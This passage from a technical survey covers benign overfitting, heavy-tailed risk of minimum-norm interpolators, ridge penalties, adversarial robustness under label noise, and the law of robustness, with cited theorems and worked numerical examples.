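The bound of Bartlett and colleagues may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, and $\delta$ cannot go below about $e^{-n/c}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ were 10, the smallest possible $\delta$ for 1,000 examples would be about $e^{-100}$, or $10^{-43}$. Lowering $\delta$ also weakens the bound, because $\log(1/\delta)$ multiplies the noise term.

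In the worked example with 1,000 training points and a million weak directions, this adds little error. For a failure chance of one in a billion, $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 21, and the noise term rises from 0.002 to about 0.04 before constants. A direct calculation happens to give the same figure. Label noise usually shifts the strong weight by about 0.03, but in roughly one training set in a billion it shifts the weight by 0.2, which makes $R$ about 0.04. This is ordinary estimation error, and ridge regression is also subject to it because it estimates the same weight from the same noisy labels.

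Lecué and Shang point out that no estimator's risk can go to zero with a failure probability as small as $e^{-c_0 n}$, for a certain constant $c_0$. Label noise can always happen to look like a signal, and the chance of that is exponentially small in $n$ but no smaller. *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ_2 interpolator (2020)* still bounds the risk with large probability for Gaussian inputs, even if the noise is heavy-tailed or adversarial, provided that the signal is strong enough.

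### One training input that nearly repeats the others

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study how $R$ varies from one training set to the next when every input direction has the same variance, 1. The input coordinates are independent, the label noise has variance 1, and the true weights are random with an average squared length of $\alpha^2$. Their risk already averages over the noise and the true weights, so only the luck of the training inputs remains. With more parameters than examples ($p > n$), the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is

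$$R = \alpha^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. The first term is a fixed bias, the error from directions that $n$ examples cannot reach. The second, the inverse trace, is the cost of fitting noise, and all the randomness is in it.

With 100 examples and 200 parameters, the eigenvalues typically lie between about 17 and 580, and the inverse trace is about 1. If one eigenvalue fell to 0.01, the inverse trace would rise by about 100, regardless of the other 99 eigenvalues.

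A tiny eigenvalue means some training input is nearly a linear combination of the others. In the simplest case, two inputs are almost identical but have different noisy labels. If they are 0.01 apart and their labels differ by 1, any linear rule that fits both needs a weight vector of length at least 100. There are no weak directions here in which such large weights would have little effect, so predictions get worse everywhere. Similarly close training points cause the tall spikes in the one-dimensional ReLU network, whose expected error is infinite.

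The geometry also gives the probability. Let $D_i$ be the distance from training input $i$ to the space spanned by the other inputs. Then

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i} = \sum_i \frac{1}{D_i^2}.$$

The other $n-1$ inputs leave $p-n+1$ directions uncovered. For $D_i$ to be below a small number $t$, the input must be nearly zero in all of these directions at once, which has a probability proportional to $t^{\,p-n+1}$. An inverse trace of $x$ needs a distance of about $1/\sqrt{x}$. So for fixed $n$ and $p$ and large $x$, with $B$ denoting the bias,

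$$P(R > B + x) \approx \text{constant}\times x^{-(|p-n|+1)/2}.$$

Zhu and Lu prove matching upper and lower bounds of this form for a wide class of continuous input distributions. The formula includes an absolute value because it also covers ordinary least squares with fewer parameters than examples, where the bias is zero. That method does not interpolate noisy data, yet it has the same heavy tail. The heavy tail comes from nearly redundant data combined with the lack of a penalty on large weights, which can occur with or without interpolation.

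They checked the exponent by simulating the inverse trace 200,000 times for each of several small matrix sizes, with the shorter side always 6. For normally distributed entries and $|p-n|$ equal to 0, 1, 3 and 5, the predicted slopes on a log-log plot are −0.5, −1, −2 and −3, and the simulated slopes were −0.495, −1.014, −2.105 and −3.290. The last slope is the furthest from its prediction, presumably because extreme values are so rare in that case. Two other input distributions gave the same pattern, and in the most extreme draws the smallest eigenvalue accounted for nearly the whole inverse trace. These experiments support the fixed-size formula and its mechanism but do not test the rates for large $n$.

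### Mostly a problem near p = n

The exponent grows with the gap between parameters and examples, so the tail thins quickly as that gap widens. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the average error added by fitting noise with Gaussian inputs. It is $n/(p-n-1)$ when $p$ is at least $n+2$, and infinite when $p$ is within 1 of $n$. The table combines this formula with Zhu and Lu's exponent for 100 examples. Its last column is calculated directly from the density of the smallest eigenvalue for Gaussian inputs.

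| Parameters | Tail exponent | Average inverse trace | Chance of an inverse trace above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | Infinite | About 30% |
| 101 | 1 | Infinite | About 5% |
| 103 | 2 | 50 | About 0.04% |
| 110 | 5.5 | 11 | About 10⁻¹³ |
| 200 | 50.5 | 1.01 | About 10⁻²⁰² |

With 101 parameters, the chance of a risk above $x$ falls only like $1/x$, which is why the mean is infinite. But this model is usually bad, not just on rare training sets. More than half of training sets give it a risk above 70, even though the noise variance is only 1. The model is at the peak of the double descent curve. With ten percent more parameters than examples, a risk in the thousands is already practically impossible.

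Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, help explain why. They describe the distribution of the fitted weights when $n$ and $p$ are large and of similar size. The minimum-norm interpolator behaves like a ridge estimator in a simpler problem, with an implicit positive penalty. For inputs of equal variance 1, this penalty is $p/n - 1$. With 100 examples, it is 1 for 200 parameters, 0.1 for 110 and 0.01 for 101, so near $p=n$ it does almost nothing to prevent large weights.

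Their result holds with high probability and describes typical training sets, so it cannot give the probability of a very rare one. Two studies of the Gaussian fluctuations around the typical risk cannot give it either. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator (2020)* derives confidence intervals for the minimum-norm estimator's risk, and *On Eigenvector Statistics of Large-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Applications (2026)* studies the part of the risk that comes from noise, for more general covariances.

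### What a ridge penalty changes

Ridge regression replaces each term $1/\mu_i$ in the noise cost by

$$\frac{\mu_i}{(\mu_i+\tau)^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. This is never more than $1/(4\tau)$. With 100 examples and $\tau = 10$, one eigenvalue can contribute at most 0.025, and all of them together at most 2.5. The bias is never more than $\alpha^2$. So Zhu and Lu's version of the risk has a ceiling, and the polynomial tail disappears.

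They also compare the two methods as $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion, with $p/n$ approaching a number $\gamma$ other than 1. The chance that the risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount is

$$\exp\left(-\left(\tfrac{|\gamma-1|}{2}+o(1)\right) n\log n\right)$$

without ridge, where $o(1)$ is a correction that vanishes as $n$ grows. This is a rate of $\exp(-\Theta(n\log n))$. With a ridge penalty that grows in proportion to $n$, the rate is $\exp(-\Omega(n^2))$, meaning that the chance is at most $e^{-cn^2}$ for some positive constant $c$. Without ridge, one eigenvalue near zero is enough. With ridge, a large share of the eigenvalues must shift together, which is far less likely. Unusually good luck without ridge also requires a collective shift, so for Gaussian inputs very lucky training sets are much rarer than very unlucky ones.

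The rate with ridge is much smaller than the rate without it, but both describe events that would practically never happen. With $p/n = 2$ and $n = 100$, the leading term without ridge is $100^{-50}$, or $10^{-100}$. The theorem omits factors that matter a lot at this size, and a direct calculation for Gaussian inputs puts the chance that one small eigenvalue adds 1 to the risk nearer $10^{-51}$.

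The averaging over label noise also hides the larger source of bad luck. In the same setting, the luck of the inputs typically moves the noise cost by about 0.02, while the luck of the labels moves it by about 0.2. The chance that the average squared noise in 100 labels comes out at twice its expected value is about $10^{-8}$, and that would roughly double the noise cost with or without ridge. Once the labels count, the chance of a fixed rise in risk is at least of order $e^{-cn}$ for both methods, and the contrast between $n\log n$ and $n^2$ no longer decides how often training goes badly. (Ridge still makes the noise cost itself smaller.)

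In *Large deviations for linear regressions*, Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2026) also find that when both the inputs and the noise vary, unusual values of the training loss have probabilities that are exponentially small in the number of parameters, with or without a ridge penalty. However, training loss is not standard risk, and it is always zero for an interpolating model without a penalty, so it can't be used to detect an unlucky sample.

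### No exact linear fit escapes

Perhaps another interpolator would avoid the heavy tail. Zhu and Lu show that none can in their setting. Let $\varepsilon$ be the list of noise values in the training labels. Any linear rule that fits the data exactly satisfies

$$X(\hat\theta - \theta^*) = \varepsilon.$$

This equation fixes the part of the weight error that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs. The rest can vary freely with the rule, but it can only make the error longer. Averaged over the noise, the squared length of the fixed part is the inverse trace. So every linear rule that fits the labels exactly, including a randomized one, has a risk at least as large as the inverse trace, and the lower bounds on the inverse trace's tail also apply to that risk.

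A developer who tunes only for average error would already choose a method without the heavy tail. Han and Xu show that, for most true weight vectors, the ridge penalty that minimizes average error is proportional to the noise variance divided by the squared length of the true weights, so it is positive whenever the labels are noisy. They also show that cross-validation, which compares penalties on held-out parts of the data, performs nearly as well as the best penalty.

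### Benign overfitting is a different regime

Zhu and Lu present their result as a limit on benign overfitting, but their inputs do not satisfy the conditions for it. Benign overfitting requires $r_0/n$ to go to zero, where $r_0$ is the effective rank. Here $r_0$ equals $p$, so the ratio stays above 1. With $p/n=2$ and $\alpha^2=1$, the typical risk is about 1.5, worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero.

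In the worked benign example, the many weak directions that make overfitting benign on average also make nearly redundant training inputs much less likely. The squared distance from one input to the span of the others is about 10, the sum of small contributions from almost a million weak directions. It would fall to half that value only if those contributions were all low together, which has a probability of about $10^{-41{,}900}$.

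An unlucky training set is also easy to detect. Since $R$ is an average over ordinary inputs, a model with a risk of 100 makes large errors on most of them, and a few dozen held-out examples would reveal the problem. The developer can then add a penalty or collect more data. It is harder to find the rare inputs that a model gets badly wrong while its average error stays low, and the distribution of $R$ provides little information about them.

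Two training sets can give the same $R$ but different failures. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems (2026)* notes that replacing one training example can noticeably change an interpolating rule but barely change its average error. In the worked example, this moves the weight vector by about 0.45, nearly half the length of the true weight vector, but changes the standard risk by only a few millionths. The prediction at the replaced input typically changes by about 1, because the rule no longer has to fit that label's noise.

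## Theory: small deliberate changes to the input

The noise stored in the weak directions causes little error on natural inputs, but someone can choose to shift an input along exactly those directions. A rule can therefore be very accurate on natural inputs but badly wrong on the same inputs after a tiny deliberate change.

### Adversarial risk of a linear rule

Adversarial risk is the average error under the most harmful changes of length up to $\rho$. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, define it for a linear rule essentially as

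$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_\rho(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sup_{\|v\|\le\rho}\left((x+v)^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta^*\right)^2\right].$$

The prediction for the changed input must still match the correct answer for the original input, because so small a change is assumed not to affect the correct answer.

The worst change is easy to find. A change $v$ moves the prediction by $v^\top\hat\theta$, which is largest when $v$ points along the weight vector, and its size is then $\rho\|\hat\theta\|$. The attacker picks the sign that adds to the existing error, so

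$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_\rho(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(|e(x)| + \rho\|\hat\theta\|\right)^2\right].$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the same kind of formula for other measures of distance, each with its own matching measure of the weights. Hao and Zhang deduce that the adversarial risk lies between $\rho^2\|\hat\theta\|^2 + R$ and twice that amount. If the standard risk $R$ is tiny, the length of the weight vector therefore determines almost everything. (Some definitions use the correct answer at the altered input instead. Then $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$ replaces $\|\hat\theta\|$, which makes little difference when most of the vector is noise.)

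In the worked example, the fitted weight vector has a length of about 10, nearly all of it from stored noise. A worst-case change of length 0.1 therefore moves the prediction by about 1. The true function has a weight vector of length 1, so a change of length 0.1 moves its output by at most 0.1. A random change of the same length moves the model's prediction by only about 0.001, because a random direction in a million dimensions is almost perpendicular to the weight vector.

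The attack would be hard to notice. A typical input has a length of about 3.3. The attack shifts each of a million coordinates by about 0.0001, while a weak coordinate normally varies by about 0.003.

Such a small change has a large effect because the stored noise values stop canceling. At a fresh input, the 1,000 training examples contribute about 0.001 each, with random signs, so they mostly cancel. The attacker moves the input slightly toward the training inputs with positive noise and away from those with negative noise. This adds about 0.001 per example, all with the same sign, for a total of about 1.

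The standard risk in this example is 0.002, and the adversarial risk for $\rho = 0.1$ is about 1.1. A rule that always predicts zero would do slightly better under attack, with a risk of 1. Yet the exponential bound for light-tailed inputs still holds, so the chance that an unaltered input produces an error of 1 is below $10^{-100}$. Testing on natural inputs would therefore not reveal the problem. With a linear rule, a developer can at least compute the length of the weight vector, which limits how much an attack of a given size can change the prediction.

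### Errors close to every input

A more flexible rule can confine each memorized error to a small region around its training input. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that an error can still lie close to every input.

They consider classification with two labels on a bounded region, where each label has some chance of occurring at every input. Their classifier fits all the noisy labels, and its predictions approach the best possible as the data grow. So the probability that a randomly drawn input is one where it disagrees with the best possible classifier goes to zero. But for any distance, however small, with enough data and with probability as close to 1 as desired, every input lies within that distance of a point where the two disagree.

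The proof starts by covering the region with finitely many small balls. With enough data, every ball contains a training example whose label is the less likely one. The classifier copies that label, so every input in the ball is close to a point where the classifier is wrong.

One of Belkin and colleagues' classifiers shows how small the patches can be. It divides the space into simplexes (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training inputs at the corners, and it averages the corner labels, giving closer corners more weight. If one corner of a 20-dimensional simplex has a wrong label, copying the nearest label gives a wrong answer in about a twentieth of the simplex, whereas averaging does so in about a millionth. Belkin and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain adversarial examples in neural networks. Random changes almost never hit such a patch, but a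 search that follows the model's gradients finds one easily.

The distance to the nearest mislabeled training input depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and 5% of them are mislabeled, a typical input is about 0.01 from the nearest of the 50 mislabeled ones. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the nearest of 50 random points is typically about 3.5 away.

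Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derived the corresponding rates for regression. They assume a smooth, bounded true function, Gaussian noise and a fixed number of dimensions $d$, and they find the lowest worst-case adversarial risk that any interpolating rule can achieve. This risk depends on $n\rho^d$, roughly the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach. When this number is small, exact fitting adds an error proportional to it. Once it reaches about 1, the risk no longer goes to zero. When it exceeds a constant times $\log n$, the risk grows like $\log(n\rho^d)$, because the attacker can pick the noisiest label within reach.

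With $\rho$ fixed, more data therefore makes an interpolating rule less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". Stopping just short of an exact fit does not help much. A rule that stays within a given distance of every label generally avoids this loss of robustness only if that distance is at least of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, about the size of the largest noise value in the sample.

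In one of their simulations, the true function is $x^3 - x$ on an interval of length 4, with 80 training points and noise of variance 0.5. An attacker who can move an input by 0.05 has about two training inputs within reach. The table gives the average squared error, taking the median over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fits the data exactly | No attack | Changes up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No | 0.072 | 0.158 |
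| Local polynomial with infinite weight at each training point | Yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor | Yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network | Yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The two local polynomials are almost equally accurate until an attacker changes the input. This kind of ReLU network produces tall spikes between training points, so it does badly even without an attacker.

Peng and Yang conclude that changing the architecture cannot make a network optimally robust if it interpolates noisy data. This result holds for a fixed dimension as the amount of data grows, but it is weak for images. With $n = 50{,}000$ training inputs in $d = 784$ dimensions, $n\rho^d$ reaches 1 when the distance $\rho$ is about 0.99, which is nearly the full range of a pixel.

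### How much data the covering argument needs

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned the covering argument into a bound for a finite training set. Suppose $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c_1$ of all inputs, each ball has probability at least $c_2/k$, and each contains inputs of one true class only. Someone flips each training label with probability $\eta$. If

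$$n \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ for changes of up to $2\rho$. Adversarial risk here is the share of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified. With ten equally likely balls, 1% of the labels flipped and $\delta = 0.01$, about 6,900 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable.

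Real data may not come in such tidy balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed both assumptions about the balls. Take any bounded, closed region that contains a share $q$ of all inputs, and let $N_{\mathrm{cov}}$ be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover it. If

$$n \ge \frac{8N_{\mathrm{cov}}}{q\,\eta}\log\frac{2N_{\mathrm{cov}}}{\delta},$$

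then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial risk of at least $q/4$. If the region contains all possible inputs, the lower bound is 1/4.

Their proof considers one true class at a time and uses only balls that contain a large enough share of the inputs. Each of these balls very probably contains a training example with a flipped label. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move every input of that class in the ball onto the flipped example. Because the proof leaves out sparse balls and the other class, it guarantees this for only a quarter of the inputs.

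The theorem makes no assumptions about the model or the training method, but it may need an enormous amount of data. If 100 balls cover the inputs, 5% of the labels are wrong and $\delta = 0.01$, it needs about 158,000 examples. For MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it needs about $10^{784}$ examples when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2. (Counting the covering cubes exactly gives $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$, which makes no practical difference.) Yet in experiments, label noise already has strong effects with 50,000 MNIST examples.

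Perhaps real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which would reduce the covering number. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea against results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its adversarial error was the same with 70% label noise and input changes of 0.001 as with 10% noise and input changes of 0.004. For the theorem to explain this, a fourfold increase in distance would have to offset a sevenfold decrease in noise. The covering number would then have to grow as it does in a space of about 1.4 dimensions, too few to be plausible for photographs.

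A better proof also can't reduce the data requirement in general. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a problem, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, in which some classifier fits $1.01^d$ noisy examples and has an adversarial risk that goes to zero as $d$ grows. For $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion. Points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that the classifier can be wrong at each mislabeled example and right almost everywhere else, including almost everywhere an attacker could reach.

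A robust way to memorize noise can therefore exist for training sets of realistic size. The theorem does not show whether ordinary training finds it.

### Label noise in trained networks

Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on a problem they could control. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples, each by adding random noise to the pixels of one of the pictures. They flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it by repeatedly following its gradients, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

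With little pixel noise, the examples were so similar that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and it remained accurate and robust. With more pixel noise, it could use the random pixels to tell the examples apart and memorize every label. At the highest noise level, over a range of flip rates, test error stayed close to zero while adversarial error jumped. In the network's internal representation, most successful attacks ended up near mislabeled training examples of the opposite class. Fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had learned the clean examples but not yet the flipped ones.

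On the full MNIST collection, too, the adversarial error rose much faster with label noise than the ordinary test error did.

Sanyal and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which fits the model to worst-case altered versions of the training inputs. After they randomized 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted all of them. The adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomized labels. But 15% of MNIST is several thousand pictures, so this network must still have memorized most of the wrong labels.

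Avoiding memorization can also cause errors on rare inputs. On CIFAR-10, the training pictures that adversarially trained networks got wrong were unusually atypical, and the networks also got some similar test pictures wrong. These are the rare but correctly labeled examples that Feldman argues a model should memorize. Label noise also cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, since Sanyal and colleagues found that removing it was not enough to make networks robust.

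The kind of label noise also matters. Paleka and Sanyal compared random errors with those of human annotators, who mislabeled about 9% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. They trained some networks to fit the human labels exactly and others to fit labels with the same rate of random errors. Random errors reduced robustness more in both collections. On CIFAR-10, the network that memorized the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

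A likely reason is that people mislabel strange pictures more often than typical ones. A strange picture has few natural inputs near it, so an attacker can seldom exploit its wrong label, whereas random errors also affect pictures that resemble thousands of others. Paleka and Sanyal confirmed that the pictures people mislabeled were more atypical than average. They also proved that, for suitable long-tailed data, adversarial risk can stay close to zero when errors are confined to the rare types, but is large for every interpolating classifier when errors occur at the same rate uniformly across the data.

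Uniform label errors are nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that uniform errors cause at least half as much adversarial risk as the same number of mislabeled examples inserted wherever they do the most harm, provided that the input changes may be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Experiments that randomize labels may therefore overstate how much ordinary labeling mistakes matter.

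That still leaves the gap between 50,000 examples and $10^{784}$, which Paleka and Sanyal attribute to inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some fits rather than others. They illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. One type of classifier changes its answer only in a tiny interval around each mislabeled point. Another type also changes it in a wide strip just above the line, so the region around each mislabeled point is shaped like a T. Both can fit the same data, but with the T-shaped regions an attacker only has to push an input slightly off the line, so far fewer examples are enough to make a constant share of inputs vulnerable.

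The worked linear example has the same feature. Its training inputs are all more than 4 apart, so changing a new input by 0.1 almost never reaches one of them, and the covering argument predicts no harm. But a linear rule extends every correction across the whole space, mostly in directions where natural inputs barely vary, rather than confining its noise to patches.

### Why the benign conditions lead to long weight vectors

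Hao and Zhang prove that this vulnerability is typical of benign overfitting in linear regression. They start from the usual benign conditions, in the sharper form due to Tsigler and Bartlett. Let $s$ be the summed variance of the weak directions. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $s/n$, then for every fixed $\rho > 0$ the minimum-norm interpolator satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta)\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{R^{\mathrm{adv}}_\rho(\hat\theta)}{\rho^2}\to\infty$$

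as $n$ grows. The true weight vector has finite length, so the true function itself is robust.

The proof bounds the expected squared length of the fitted weights from below by a constant times

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{s}.$$

In the worked example this is 100, the squared length of the stored noise. The noise condition holds easily, since $s/n$ is only 0.01.

Making the weak directions stronger would shorten the weight vector, because each direction could then fit the noise with less weight. But the weak directions also act as a ridge penalty of strength $s$ on the signal. In the example, $s$ would have to be 1,000 to bring the stored noise down to length 1. That penalty would halve the weight on the strong direction and raise the standard risk from 0.002 to about 0.25. The standard risk generally vanishes only if $s$ becomes small compared with $n$, and then $n\sigma^2/s$ grows without limit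 unless the noise also shrinks.

An explicit ridge penalty seems the obvious remedy. Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang prove that for every penalty $\lambda > 0$

$$\frac{R(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\|\theta^*\|^2\,R(\hat\theta_0)} + \frac{R^{\mathrm{adv}}_\rho(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\rho^2}\to\infty,$$

where $\hat\theta_0$ is the minimum-norm interpolator. They summarize this by saying that no single penalty makes both risks small. The theorem measures standard risk relative to the interpolator's, however, and the interpolator's risk is itself going to zero. A penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded must make the standard risk many times larger than the interpolator's, but the standard risk might still go to zero more slowly.

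The further conditions require that the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly, so that the signal reaches into fairly weak directions. The worked example doesn't satisfy them, because its whole signal is in one strong direction. A direct calculation shows how much a penalty helps there, with $\rho = 0.1$:

| Added ridge penalty | Standard risk | Length of weight vector | Adversarial risk |
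|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.0021 | 10.0 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.0019 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| 90 | 0.0091 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

The smaller penalty cuts the adversarial risk by a factor of seven and also slightly lowers the standard risk. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that no real conflict exists when a few strong directions carry the signal, since a rule could then use only those directions. In practice, it is hard to know which directions to keep.

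Adversarial training may have no effect if the input changes it trains against are too small. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for linear regression with more parameters than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator is also a solution to adversarial training against changes up to a certain size, which one can compute from the training data. In the worked example this size is about 0.03, so training against smaller changes would return the same rule, with all its stored noise.

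Hao and Zhang extend the result about exact fitting to neural networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and it behaves much like a linear model built from the gradients at its starting weights. With fixed label noise, high-dimensional inputs and slowly decaying variances, the standard risk again goes to zero while the adversarial risk diverges. They find this surprising partly because the law of robustness, a theorem connecting smooth fits with large numbers of parameters, had suggested that bigger models might be more robust. Their result does not cover networks that learn new features during training, as most useful networks do.

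### Harm from interpolation without noise

This divergence requires noise. Without it, the minimum-norm rule is the projection of the true weight vector onto the span of the training inputs. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so an attack of size $\rho$ can't move the prediction by more than $\rho\|\theta^*\|$. Hao and Zhang conclude that in their model the vulnerability comes from fitting noise.

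But Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove that a ridge penalty can lower adversarial risk even when every label is correct. Their inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in all directions, and the number of dimensions $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. The attacker may only move inputs perpendicular to the true weight vector, so the correct answer never changes. If the true weights have length 1 and $P$ is the squared length of the part of the fitted vector that is perpendicular to them, the adversarial risk approaches

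$$R + \rho^2 P + \rho\sqrt{\frac{8PR}{\pi}}.$$

With twice as many dimensions as examples, the interpolator has $R = 0.5$ and $P = 0.25$. The data contain no noise, but the examples span only half of the directions, and the projection of the true vector onto them is not fully aligned with the true vector. For $\rho = 0.4$ the formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.77. A suitable ridge penalty raises $R$ to 0.52 but lowers $P$ to 0.19, and the adversarial risk falls to 0.75. A small penalty helps because, as the penalty increases from zero, $P$ falls immediately while $R$ at first hardly changes.

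The gain is modest here but can be large against stronger attacks. For $\rho = 2$, the interpolator's risk is about 2.6, while always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

This result is compatible with that of Hao and Zhang, who show that without noise the adversarial risk doesn't explode. Donhauser and colleagues show that even without noise, it is higher than it needs to be. Their setting is also not one of benign overfitting, since the interpolator's standard risk is still half that of always predicting zero.

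They found a similar effect in classification. In one experiment, flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the adversarial risk of an unpenalized classifier, because the classifier could no longer fit all the examples. A well-chosen ridge penalty lowered the risk more than flipping labels did.

### Classifiers that memorize noise and remain robust

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves, by contrast, that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every wrong label and still have nearly the best possible adversarial risk. The inputs form two clouds centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with random variation of constant size in each of $d$ dimensions. The share of wrong labels, $\eta$, is at most a small constant. With $n$ training examples, $d$ must be at least of order $n^2\log n$ and also of order $n\|\mu\|^2$.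 The attacker can move each input by less than a constant distance, while the separation between the clouds grows faster than $d^{1/4}$. If that distance is Euclidean, the adversarial risk approaches $\eta$, the error that wrong labels cause for any classifier.

A small case shows why this doesn't contradict the regression results. It has 20 training examples, two of them mislabeled, in 10,000 dimensions, with the centers about 16 from the origin. For simplicity, the classifier is the minimum-norm rule that fits the labels $+1$ and $-1$ exactly. A direct calculation gives a weight vector of length about 0.04 and a score of about 0.27 for a typical new input from the positive cloud. A change of length 1 moves the score by at most about 0.04, so an attacker would need a change of length nearly 7 to flip the answer.

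This would be a poor regression rule because it predicts 0.27 in the positive cloud, where the average label is about 0.8. The prediction is far too low because the 10,000 noisy directions act as a penalty of about 10,000, which shrinks the signal heavily. Classification depends only on the sign of the score, so it can still work under a penalty strong enough to keep the stored noise small. Under that penalty, a regression rule's standard risk would not vanish.

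Hao and Zhang's result requires a noise variance much larger than $s/n$. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, $s$ is about $d$, so $s/n$ is at least of order $n\log n$, while the variance of a $\pm 1$ label is at most 1. The noise is therefore low in the sense that it is far below this threshold, even if its rate stays constant as the data grow. The covering argument does not apply either, because with so few examples in so many dimensions, nearly all new inputs are far from any mislabeled example.

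Chen and colleagues tested how separation affects adversarial risk, using 50 training examples with 10% wrong labels. When $\|\mu\|$ grew like $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, the adversarial risk fell steadily toward 10% as the dimension $d$ increased. When $\|\mu\|$ grew only like $d^{0.2}$, the risk fell at first and then rose again. The classifier had zero training error in every case.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. This guarantee also requires a strong signal and an attack that is small relative to that signal. The data contain irrelevant random patches but no flipped labels, so the result does not show that a transformer can memorize wrong labels and remain robust.

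## Theory: whether more parameters allow a smoother fit

A linear rule that stores noise has a long weight vector, and the length of that vector determines how far a small change to the input can move the prediction. The Lipschitz constant extends this measure to any function. It is the largest change in the function's output per unit change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x\neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

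The Lipschitz constant of a linear rule is the length of its weight vector, which is about 10 in the worked example. If a model has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, changing any input by a distance $\rho$ changes the output by at most $L\rho$. A small Lipschitz constant would therefore guarantee that small changes to an input, even deliberate ones, have little effect on the output. The hope is that a model with enough parameters could memorize noisy labels and still have a small Lipschitz constant.

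### The law of robustness

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that a network needs more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. They considered $n$ random training inputs on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, each labeled by a coin flip. A network with one hidden layer can fit such labels with about $n/d$ neurons. According to the conjecture, a network with $k$ neurons that fits them has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Keeping the constant bounded would then take about one neuron per training example, $d$ times as many as fitting alone. When they trained networks with $n$ neurons, the steepest slope they found stayed roughly the same as $d$ grew. With $10n/d$ neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

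A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers almost any kind of model. It concerns models that fit the data below the noise level, meaning that their average squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Even the true function has a training error of about $\sigma^2$, so a model can get clearly below that only by fitting noise. With high probability, every such model with $p$ parameters satisfies

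$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ \ge\ \text{constant}\times\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the conjecture, because a network with $k$ neurons has about $kd$ parameters.

With 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a model with 1,000 parameters might fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least of order 32. This lower bound falls to order 10 with 10,000 parameters and to order 1 with a million.

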